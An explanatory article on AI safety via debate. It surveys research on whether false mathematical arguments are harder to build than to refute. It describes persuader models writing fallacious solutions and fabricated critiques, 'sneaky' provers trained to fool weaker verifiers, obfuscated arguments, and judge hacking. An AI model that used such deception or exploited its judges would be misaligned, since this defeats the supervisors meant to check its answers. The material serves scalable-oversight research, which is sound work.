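# Refuting a false argument versus constructing one: what mathematics debates between language models show

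## What does the debate proposal assume about truth and falsehood?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems to give truthful answers to questions that their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question, a judge decides which won, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in the 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*. It belongs to the field of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor, whether a person or a smaller model, can supervise a stronger system.

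The debate proposal addresses a limit of most training, which relies on somebody being able to tell good work from bad. For easy tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. For harder ones, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success. For still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaws, but the person may not be able to tell whether an alleged flaw is real. The criticism then needs a critic of its own, and so on, and debate turns this series of criticisms into a game that ends.

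Both debaters see the question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The judge's instruction can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so neither debater benefits from letting the other's error pass. To win, a debater only needs to show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others hold. This keeps debates short because the two sides can follow one disagreement to its end instead of going through the whole case.

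Irving and colleagues rested the usefulness of debate on the claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They said that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. They supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory and a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were picked at random, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures.

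The debate proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The hope behind the proposal is that, if this is true, training will settle at a point where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, since neither could do better by lying. If it is false, the same training rewards the better liar. The debaters must also be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. The claim also depends on the judge, because a refutation that the judge cannot follow does not help the debater who makes it.

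### A sum about sweets

A small example illustrates the claim. A jar holds 48 sweets. Its owner gives away half of them, then a third of the rest. How many are left?

In the correct solution, half of 48 is 24, so 24 sweets remain. A third of 24 is 8, which leaves 16. A persuader, meaning a model that argues for a wrong answer or against a correct one, might start the same way but then take a third of 48, which is 16, and subtract it from 24 to get 8. This is a fallacious solution, one that looks valid but contains a wrong step and reaches a wrong answer. All the arithmetic is right, but one sentence is enough to refute it: the owner gave away a third of the remaining 24 sweets, so the second gift was 8. The judge can check that against the wording of the question.

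If the correct solution comes first instead, the persuader can attack it by saying, "The solution takes a third of 24, but the jar held 48 sweets, so the second gift was 16 and only 8 are left." This is a fabricated critique, an objection that names a fault the correct solution does not have. The mistake is the same as before, but it is now in the objection rather than the solution.

### Four abilities in one sentence

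"Harder to lie than to refute a lie" combines at least four tasks that a model may do well or badly. One is constructing the fallacious solution that ends in 8. Another is finding the wrong step in it, which is the job of a critic, a model that checks whether and where another's solution is wrong. The defender, the model that holds the correct answer of 16, also has to keep to it while the persuader argues that the third should come out of 48. The remaining task is getting the judge to see which model is right.

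A model might have some of these abilities without the others. It might find the wrong step immediately but explain it too poorly to convince the judge. It might also criticize other solutions well but abandon its own at the first confident objection, as language models sometimes do.

There is some direct evidence that finding a flaw and convincing a judge of it are different skills. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on mathematics problems in two ways, both guided by the known answers. The critic learned to sort solutions into correct and incorrect accurately when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for persuading a weaker judge model of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its feedback was noisy.

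Debates between people show a similar division. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked experienced debaters to argue about short stories that the judge could not read, then examined the judges' mistakes. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing sides, so nobody could respond to the judge's final reasoning. More skilful debaters would help with the first problem but might do little about the second.

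### Two ways to be dishonest

Fallacious solutions and fabricated critiques should be treated separately because they give the honest side different tasks. The honest side has to find the false step in a fallacious solution, but when a fabricated critique targets a correct solution, it has to show that the alleged error isn't there. The persuader can attack any step of a forty-step solution, and the defender must be able to justify whichever one it picks.

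Irving and colleagues did consider this kind of attack. They imagined a debater who claims that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is a particular lemma on page 1729. Naming the first mistake commits the accuser to one place, which prevents them from switching from one complaint to the next. The two sides can then break the disputed step into smaller inferences until they reach one the judge can check. In the sweets example that takes a single move, since the dispute is over what "the remainder" refers to.

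The safeguard is weaker when nobody has to say where an error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems and described two forms of dishonesty. In one, the dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few wrong steps that neither side can locate, and the honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere. In the other, the honest debater gives a long and sound argument, and the dishonest one claims that it must contain an error somewhere. These look almost the same to the judge, who sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other does not. Spot checks hardly help, because nearly every step of the bad argument is correct too.

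Success against one kind of dishonesty therefore may not carry over to the other. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on programming and logic problems with five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often, while the rate at which they rejected correct answers hardly changed. These results suggest that critics can help judges catch fallacious solutions. They are much weaker evidence about fabricated critiques, because the critic was free to agree with a solution and had no need to invent faults. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training set-up, by contrast, the critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct, so it could get a reward against a correct solution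 only by fabricating a critique.

### Measuring whether truth wins

The truth advantage is how much more often the side with the correct answer wins than the side with the wrong one, when both are equally capable. If two copies of one model argue for 16 (the correct answer) and 8, and the judge picks 16 in 70 of 100 debates, the truth advantage is 40 percentage points. In debates like this, where exactly one side is correct, that side's win rate equals the judge's accuracy.

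Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured the advantage of arguing for the correct answer with Elo ratings, as used in chess. A side rated d points above its opponent has a predicted win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 76% when d is 200. They gave each model one rating for debates in which it argued for the correct answer and another for debates in which it argued for the wrong one. The ratings favoured the correct answer, and the gap was larger for the more persuasive models. They concluded that on their questions "telling the truth is easier than lying", and noted that this was a central assumption of the 2018 proposal.

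Their questions were about stories that only the debaters could read, which created an information gap. Irving and colleagues had recommended this as a stand-in for a reasoning gap, in which everyone sees the same problem but the debaters are better at working it out. At the time, few systems were better than people at anything worth debating. The difference between the two gaps matters for the claim about lying. When the text is hidden, an honest debater can often win by quoting the right passage. In the sweets problem, the judge has already read the question, so the honest debater has to win by explaining. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two settings across nine sets of questions. Debate clearly helped judges who could not see the text, but gave little or no advantage over answering alone when nothing was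 hidden.

A reasoning gap also complicates the measurement, because a judge who can do the sum will pick 16 whatever the debaters say. The result will then look like a truth advantage although nobody refuted anything, so the judge's accuracy without any help is needed for comparison.

The other usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues introduced it and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst case of training on human approval, where people cannot tell true answers from false ones. Judges in their experiment were right 74% of the time with a consultant and 84% with a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. Beating consultancy is a modest achievement, though, because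 a consultant told to defend falsehoods half the time is a poor adviser, as Kenton and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper. Some experimenters now let the consultant argue for the answer it rates as correct.

### Why mathematics, and what would count as evidence

Mathematics is probably about the most favorable subject for the claim. Researchers know the correct answer, so they can score every debate. A wrong solution usually contains a specific faulty step that a critic can point to and a judge can inspect. Mathematical terms also have fairly fixed meanings. In physics debates, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, found that dishonest debaters escaped by using ambiguous phrases like "the displacement of the iceberg" and shifting the meaning depending on what the opponent had just attacked. They were "fairly confident that debate will work fine for formal mathematics", where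 every step of a proof follows explicit rules, and turned to physics puzzles because they expected to learn more from them. Most debate experiments with language models use problems in ordinary language, so debaters can still quibble over meanings to some extent.

The research group Arcadia Alignment started with checkable tasks because it reasoned that if debate training brings no improvement there, it almost certainly will not on vaguer ones. Failure in mathematics would therefore be a reason to doubt that debate will work for questions of policy or research strategy. Success would be weaker evidence that it will, because on such questions a plausible bad argument may be far harder to tell from a good one.

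In mathematics, experiments usually score only the final answer. Someone who carelessly works out a third of 48 and writes down 16 has the right answer to the sweets problem for the wrong reason. If a critic correctly objects to the reasoning and the judge therefore rejects the answer, the judge is mistaken. As Kenton and colleagues noted in 2026, a judge who has spotted bad reasoning may then have to solve the whole problem to give the right verdict, which makes refutation less easy than it was supposed to be.

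The claim would gain support if equally capable debaters argued over problems that the judge can read but not reliably solve, and the correct side won clearly more often, both when exposing a fallacious solution and when withstanding a fabricated critique. Judges should also do better with the debate than without it, and the advantage should persist or grow as the debaters become more skilled. The claim would lose support if equally strong critics could not find wrong steps, defenders abandoned correct answers, or judges sided with invented objections. If a critic finds the flaw but fails to persuade the judge, that counts against debate with that judge, but leaves open whether a better judge would have been enough.

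It is less clear how large the advantage must be. Barnes and colleagues reasoned that honesty is the best strategy if the judge prefers it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. In practice they aimed for judges who pick the correct answer in over 90% of debates after at most ten minutes of reading, because they wanted an advantage that nobody could mistake for luck. Beating every dishonest strategy is harder than winning most debates. Suppose the correct side wins 80% of debates overall but loses most of those where the persuader uses one kind of fabricated critique. The average seems to support the claim, but a persuader trained to win would learn to use that critique in every debate.

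## Why might a false proof be easier to refute than to build?

If a proof's premises are true and its steps are valid, its conclusion must be true, so any argument for a false conclusion contains at least one false premise or invalid step. In a debate over such an argument, the persuader has to make every step look right, while the critic has to expose only one error. A longer proof gives the persuader more to defend but also makes the flaw harder to find, and much of the theory of debate is about which of these effects matters more.

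Only deduction guarantees that a misleading argument contains a specific step the critic can object to. Irving and colleagues gave the example of simulating a process that involves chance. A dishonest debater could choose random events that are each plausible but together produce an extremely improbable outcome. The critic would then have no single step to object to.

### Finding one bad step in ten rounds

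Suppose a persuader presents a calculation of 1,024 steps in which only step 700 is wrong, and the judge has time to check one step. The persuader first has to state the value after step 512. The critic agrees with it, so the error must come later. The persuader then states the value after step 768 and the critic disputes it, so the error must be between steps 513 and 768. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute. Because 1,024 is 2^10, ten rounds leave only step 700. Both sides agree on the value after step 699, so the judge only has to compute step 700 from it. A calculation of about a million steps would take twenty rounds.

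Halving also exposes a fabricated critique. If all 1,024 steps are right and a dishonest critic insists the answer is wrong, the critic has to accept or dispute the defender's value at each midpoint. After ten rounds the critic is committed to disputing one step, and the judge can see that it is correct.

Irving and colleagues applied the idea to counting prime numbers. One debater states how many primes lie below a very large number, and how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the opponent says which. The debaters repeat this with the disputed half until only one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. For a range up to 2^100 this takes about 100 rounds, whereas a direct count would require testing more than 10^30 numbers.

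This works only if the critic can tell, in every round, which half contains the error. A critic who has done the whole calculation can do this easily by comparing values. In the prime example, the critic would need to know the true count for every range that comes up.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues also proved a more general result, with a computer program in place of the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single model gives this judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle the questions in NP, the class of questions for which a correct "yes" has a proof that such a program can check.

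A statement is harder to get past a judge when an opponent can reply to it. A single model answering question q only needs a statement x that the judge accepts, written H(q, x) = 1. In a debate of two statements, the first debater needs an x that the judge still accepts whatever the reply y, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Longer debates add further replies in the same alternating pattern. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

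PSPACE includes all of NP and is believed to include much more. One problem in PSPACE that is thought to lie outside NP is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited. A novice cannot tell who is ahead in the middle of a game, but can count the score after two perfect players have finished it.

The 2018 result depends largely on the assumption of perfect play. As *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes, it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and a critic like that always knows which half of a proof is bad. The theorem therefore shows that the honest debater wins when neither side misses anything, but it leaves open whether lying is harder than refuting when debaters make mistakes. Irving and colleagues did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

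### Flaws that neither side can find

In their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano encountered long arguments with a few wrong steps that neither side could locate. They called these obfuscated arguments. A critic facing one can have a sound argument for the opposite conclusion and still be unable to find the flaw.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them flawed, and a judge can inspect only one step. A critic who doesn't know where the flaw is will send the judge to it once in 1,000 attempts on average. In the other 999, the judge sees a correct step, just as they would in a sound argument. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be flawed or sound, seeing one correct step would lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw only to 49.97%. Inspecting 100 different steps and finding no flaw would lower it only to 47%. The judge would have to inspect 950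 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

Halving does not help a critic who has to guess. In the 1,024-step calculation, the chance of guessing the right half ten times in a row is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, the same as the chance of picking the bad step at random. A critic who picks the right half 90% of the time reaches the bad step in only 35% of debates, and reaching it in 90% of debates takes 99% reliability in each round. Researchers have to measure how reliably language models pick the right half, because it can't be worked out from the theory.

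Obfuscated arguments can also be cheap to make. Barnes and Christiano described a recipe in formal logic. Suppose the persuader wants to defend a false statement F. It picks another statement, A, which as far as anyone can tell is equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F, so one of them must be wrong. The first is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because F is false. Nobody knows whether A is true, so nobody knows which claim to attack. When the critic picks one, the persuader defends it by splitting it in the same way with a new uncertain statement. Ten levels of splitting would give an argument with 1,024 pieces, exactly one of them false. But a debate follows only one path through the argument, so the persuader needs just ten uncertain statements and does not have to locate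 the flaw. Here the false argument is easy to build and hard to refute, which is the reverse of the assumption behind the debate proposal.

Their other example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes. A persuader can deny that it has prime factors by claiming that there are none below some number X and none above X. The critic can use a standard test to show that the number is not prime, and therefore that at least one of the two claims is false. But a critic who could tell which claim was false for any X could find the factors by repeatedly halving the search range, and RSA encryption relies on those factors being extremely hard to find.

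Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work in a debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They found the obfuscated arguments about physics harder to tell from honest ones. Mathematics is vulnerable too, since, as they noted, people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can make random choices. Most of the theoretical gain from adding an opponent therefore disappears. They added that if there is enough computing power to check that many steps, the debaters might as well write out their proofs in full and have a trained model read them for errors.

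### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Later theory tries to recover some of the gain without assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set two requirements for a debate protocol. The debater arguing for the correct solution should need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge should need only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is. In their example, a person could give training feedback on a legal contract of any length by reading a small, fixed number of its sentences. They proved that suitable protocols exist in several settings, including one in which human judgements are partly random.

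This adds a guarantee for honest debaters of realistic strength. The guarantee assumes that the honest debater can solve the problem by a step-by-step procedure whose individual steps a person could judge. A debater who has carried out the procedure knows the correct result at each step and can therefore use the halving argument. The assumption suits a long calculation better than a problem whose answer the debater knows some other way. Barnes and Christiano observed that an expert's confidence often rests on experience and specialised concepts, which the expert may be unable to turn into an explicit argument that a layperson could check.

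*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses obfuscated arguments by changing the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each is true, not find the false one. The prover then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

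In the logic example, the estimator can give "A" and "if A, then F" a probability of 50% each while still holding that they are not both true. A prover who doesn't know whether A is true can't say whether either estimate is too high or too low. The ignorance that made the obfuscated argument easy to build therefore also prevents the prover from winning.

The difficulty moves to the honest prover, who has to meet demanding conditions. In a later online comment, Irving listed them as stability, compactness and the prover's ability to answer correctly the claims that come up. Stability means that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. A long chain of reasoning easily fails this test. If each of 1,000 independent steps has a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole chain has about a 90% chance, but at 99.9% per step it has only about a 37% chance. A dishonest estimator could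 therefore make a correct proof look doubtful by lowering each estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and it would be very hard to show that any one estimate was wrong. Ordinary mathematical proofs tend to be chains of this kind, so it is unclear how much of mathematics the guarantee covers unless somebody finds more robust arguments for the same results.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calculates how the chance of catching a wrong answer falls as arguments become less stable. Its measure of sensitivity, ρ, is roughly the number of separate ways in which wrong answers to smaller questions could overturn the conclusion. If an argument has d levels, the protocol catches a wrong final answer with probability ρ^(−d). An argument that splits in two at each level and needs both halves to be right has a ρ of 2, so with ten levels the probability is 1 in 1,024, the same as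 for blind guessing above. ρ is closer to 1 if the conclusion would fail only when most of the evidence failed together. With a ρ of 1.1 and ten levels, the probability is 39%. Designers can thus accept more fragile arguments if they use more computing power to check them.

*How to Avoid Debate* instead removes the opponent and studies protocols that aim for the same double efficiency with a single model and a verifier.

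Experiments have so far shown little about how much obfuscated arguments matter in practice. Irving wrote in the same comment that the experiments after the original paper were too underpowered to detect the problem, and that he hoped to see datasets built to probe for it. If the honest side usually wins in an experiment, that may be only because no persuader tried a good obfuscated argument.

### When the judge's mistakes are predictable

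All of these arguments depend on the judge correctly checking something small at the end. Random mistakes do limited damage. If a judge misjudges the final step 10% of the time, the honest side still wins 90% of the debates that reach that step, and a majority of three independent judges would be right 97% of the time.

Systematic mistakes are more serious because the debaters influence which step the judge checks. A judge might assess 99% of steps correctly but never object when a proof divides by an expression that might be zero. A persuader could put that mistake into every flawed solution, and the critic could lead the judge to the right line and still lose. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, rather than by being right, is called judge hacking.

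*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) showed that a judge's errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Voudouris and colleagues argued that a judge has to be reliable even on the worst claims a dishonest debater can steer towards, not just accurate on average.

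Irving and colleagues raised a milder form of this worry in their 2018 proposal. They noted that people tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that debate works only when judges are above some threshold of ability. One remedy they suggested was a majority vote among several judges. Voudouris and colleagues similarly proposed diverse juries, because a vote can't correct a mistake that all the judges share.

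Carro and colleagues tested juries of language models on factual questions about science and technology. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve results. Discussion among the judges raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels without that diversity fell from 51% to 48%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In three-judge panels without diversity, a judge who alone held the correct answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer switched to the correct one 18% of the time. In mixed panels the figures were 19% and 26%, so lone judges were more likely to switch to the correct answer than to abandon it.

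The result for the uniform panels is weak evidence against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though Carro and colleagues saw it as a possible challenge. The experimenters instructed the judges to start with a true or a false belief, and those given the false belief may simply have followed that instruction more rigidly. The judges were also discussing a debate among themselves, which is different from a critic exposing a flaw. The mixed panels varied both the models and their personas, so it is hard to say which kind of diversity helped.

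Language models may have a more basic weakness as judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) examined training in which a model learns from its own verdicts without a correct answer to compare against. This training assumes that the verdicts reflect whether answers are right, and Zhou found that the assumption fails for structural reasons.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* suggests that an opponent might still protect against judge hacking, even if it rarely finds the decisive flaw. The paper follows up on the 2018 experiment in which debaters revealed pixels to a judge. With a fixed judge, accuracy fell under consultancy as the agent became more capable, but stayed level under debate. However, debate barely did better than combining the judge's verdicts over random selections of pixels. The experimenters concluded that the opponent mostly kept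 the agent from exploiting the judge, and that the mechanism from complexity theory probably did not explain the result. When they trained the judges as well, debate was only about as effective as consultancy.

### Proofs that a computer can check

With a formal proof checker, nobody has to search for the flaw or persuade anyone that it exists. In Lean, a widely used checker, the author writes a proof in a formal language and a program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It therefore catches one flaw among 1,000 steps as reliably as one among ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to formalise their theorem about debates with partly random human judgements.

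The obfuscated argument for F also fails in Lean. The persuader has to prove both "A" and "if A, then F", and cannot assume A just because it is plausible. One of the two is false, and Lean will not accept a proof of it if Lean's rules are consistent and the program has no bugs. This is the extreme case of the asymmetry, because a false proof is impossible to build and Lean rejects wrong steps automatically.

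However, Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means the same as the original question. In the problem about the 48 sweets, Lean would accept a proof of the persuader's calculation, 24 − 48/3 = 8, because the equation is true. The error is writing "a third of the rest" as 48/3, and someone has to read the question to notice it.

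## How well can models build false solutions, and how well can they find the flaw?

To win with a fallacious solution, a persuader must be able to write one, and the language models of 2024 were surprisingly bad at this. In spring 2024, a small course project tried to stage debates about abstract algebra, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. The prompt told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to argue for an assigned wrong answer and not to deviate from it. By default, GPT-4's arguments admitted or hinted that the assigned answer was wrong. In the sweets problem, a persuader making this mistake would set out to defend 8, mention that only 24 sweets were left to take a third of, and end up conceding 16.

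A debate shows little about whether lies are hard to refute if the persuader's arguments defeat themselves, since the critic has nothing to do. The project addressed this with four prompts. The first asked GPT-4 to answer the question as well as it could. The second gave it the wrong answer and asked what mistakes might lead there. The third had it pick one mistake and describe exactly what would have to happen, and the last asked for a complete solution based on that mistake, in the style of a confident student. Self-defeating arguments almost disappeared. The project did not test whether the new solutions fooled a judge, because its weaker judge, GPT-3.5, was too erratic. Changing "think about" to "think thoroughly through" in the instructions lowered its score from seven out of eight to two.

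### Unable or unwilling?

Companies train chat models to be honest, which may have kept GPT-4 from writing fallacies it was capable of. GPT-4 may also have lacked the skill, since hiding one error among sound steps takes planning. The four prompts don't distinguish between these explanations, because they present the lie as a reconstruction of a student's mistake, which might bypass honesty training, and also break the job into easy stages, which would help a model that lacked the skill. If honesty training was the obstacle, debate experiments with ordinary chat models overstate the truth advantage, and some of it would disappear once training rewarded winning.

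A more direct test is to reward a model for convincing falsehoods and see whether it learns to produce them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school word problems much like the one about sweets. They trained one model, the prover, to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" depending on its prompt, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing each solution was. They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that scored highly and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that did.

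To calculate the reward, the researchers had the prover write a batch of solutions to a problem in one role, then subtracted the batch's average score from each solution's score to get V′. A solution with V′ at or below zero earned −1, whatever its answer. A solution with a positive V′ earned +V′ if its correctness matched the role and −V′ otherwise. A sneaky prover therefore gained most from a wrong solution that scored far above its other attempts. In each round, the researchers first trained a new verifier to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, including solutions from earlier rounds' provers, and then trained the prover against it.

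In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but it needed more training each round to do so. The researchers also attacked the verifiers with provers trained only to be sneaky. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power was vulnerable to some of these attacks until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power.

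The fallacies also improved. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound, with a single local flaw such as mistranslating words into an equation. The persuader's solution about sweets has the same error. GPT-4 scored the solutions piece by piece and still gave the worst piece a very low mark, so a stronger reader could apparently locate the flaw. People working under a time limit judged the sneaky solutions fairly well at first and less well in later rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues describe this test with people as a pilot with design flaws.

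Inability is therefore a poor explanation for school mathematics, at least once a model has been trained to deceive. That training may have taught the prover new skills as well as removing a reluctance to deceive, so the result does not show what GPT-4 could have done in 2024 without it. Some experiments make false solutions even easier to construct. A baseline in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the sneaky prover the correct answer along with the problem, so it doesn't have to solve the problem before writing a misleading solution.

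### False proofs that nobody asked to be deceptive

Models also write false proofs by accident, when a user asks them to prove something that isn't true. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, collected more than 600 problems from high-school mathematics competitions held in 2025 and had GPT-5-mini turn them into plausible false statements. One problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asked for a proof of the false claim that the difference was 40. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad refined the statements and threw out the weak ones, which left 504.

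GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested, but it still "proved" the false statement 29.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.2% of the time. On the problems that required a proof, GPT-5's rate was 21.5% when it had solved the original problem and 47.7% when it had not, so much of the failure seems to come from not understanding the problem. The 21.5% is harder to explain that way, because in those cases GPT-5 could prove the true statement and still "proved" the false one.

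A newer test, from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), uses statements from the abstracts of research mathematics papers published between February and April 2026, altered to contradict the papers. A model passed if it recognised the statement as false or admitted that it could not prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. GPT-5.4 failed most of the time despite its skill at writing proofs, which had earned it 95% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad.

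These results show that models can easily produce false proofs, but not that the flaws are hard to find, because the graders recorded only whether a model tried to prove the false statement. The low scores also do not mean that the same models would be equally poor critics. A request for a proof implies that the statement is true, whereas a critic in a debate knows that something may be wrong.

### Finding the wrong step

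Most tests of critics require them to find the first error. In *FaithSieve* (2026), the critic receives a problem and a proof divided into numbered steps, and must answer either "correct" or the number of the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable. Binary accuracy is how often the critic correctly judges whether the proof is valid. Exact accuracy also requires it to identify the right step when the proof is invalid. Suppose a critic rejects the flawed solution ending in 8 sweets by claiming that half of 48 is not 24. Its answer counts as correct for binary accuracy but not for exact accuracy, and it would lose a debate to an opponent who could show that half of 48 is 24.

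A model that can solve a problem may still fail to find the mistake in someone else's solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that most models struggled to pinpoint the first wrong step in students' solutions, even when given a correct solution. Having the model first write a corrected version of the student's work helped more. But Qwen2.5-72B-Math often kept the student's error and made a new one later, which made the final answer match the reference. In one example, it could solve the problem unaided, including the step the student had got wrong.

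Harder problems separate strong critics from weak ones. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answer 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians graded the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. The researchers then tested 29 models as critics. The main measure, balanced accuracy, averages a critic's success rates on correct and on flawed solutions, so a critic that approves everything scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 89.7% when it judged every step but the researchers counted only whether the whole solution passed, and 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step.

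Weak critics failed mainly by approving nearly every solution. Judging from its scores, Llama 3.3 70B named the first wrong step in only about 1% of the flawed solutions. More reasoning per attempt helped, but a majority vote over up to 16 attempts with little reasoning by a small model made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a solution requires attention to each step in turn.

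The earliest error in a long proof may be trivial, so Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts annotate whole proofs and separate fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. Their test contains 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral problems. A second model compared each critic's explanation with the experts' notes to measure how often the critic rejected an invalid proof for the right reason.

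| Critic | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% |

Even the best critics found the real flaw in only slightly more than half of the invalid proofs. This measure matters most for debate, because a critic that rejects a proof for a bad reason gives the persuader an easy reply. However, the proofs were unusually hard to judge, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept those on which an automatic checker gave different verdicts when asked repeatedly.

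Results on olympiad proofs are more favourable. Dekoninck and colleagues used a panel of three models to grade models' proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then checked the results by hand. The panel's scores and the human scores were nearly identical, but the sample had six problems and the individual graders differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 66.1%, for example, while the human reviewers gave it 47.0%. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three larger collections of olympiad-level proofs and found balanced accuracies between 76.6% and 87.7%.

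Critics sometimes missed errors because they repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. In other cases they noticed a gap, filled it with their own argument and credited that argument to the author. One remedy was to tell the critic to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Across twelve such specialised prompts, the open model gpt-oss-120b found all but a few of the errors in 140 flawed proofs at least once. The model could therefore find most of the errors, but no single prompt made it do so every time.

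### Finding faults that are not there

A critic can catch more errors by objecting more often. With some of the prompts that Naik and colleagues tuned for finding errors, models rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. GPT-5.5 shows the same tendency in the table. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated a conventional omission, an equivalent wording or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

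Objections to an omission or odd notation are milder than the objection that a third of 24 sweets should have been a third of 48, because the omission or odd notation does exist. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, found that their critic seldom missed a critical error, and that the issues it wrongly called critical still almost always needed some revision. Overstating an issue in this way is harmless when the author can revise the proof. In a debate, the persuader could present the same omission as fatal, and the defender would have to convince the judge that it isn't.

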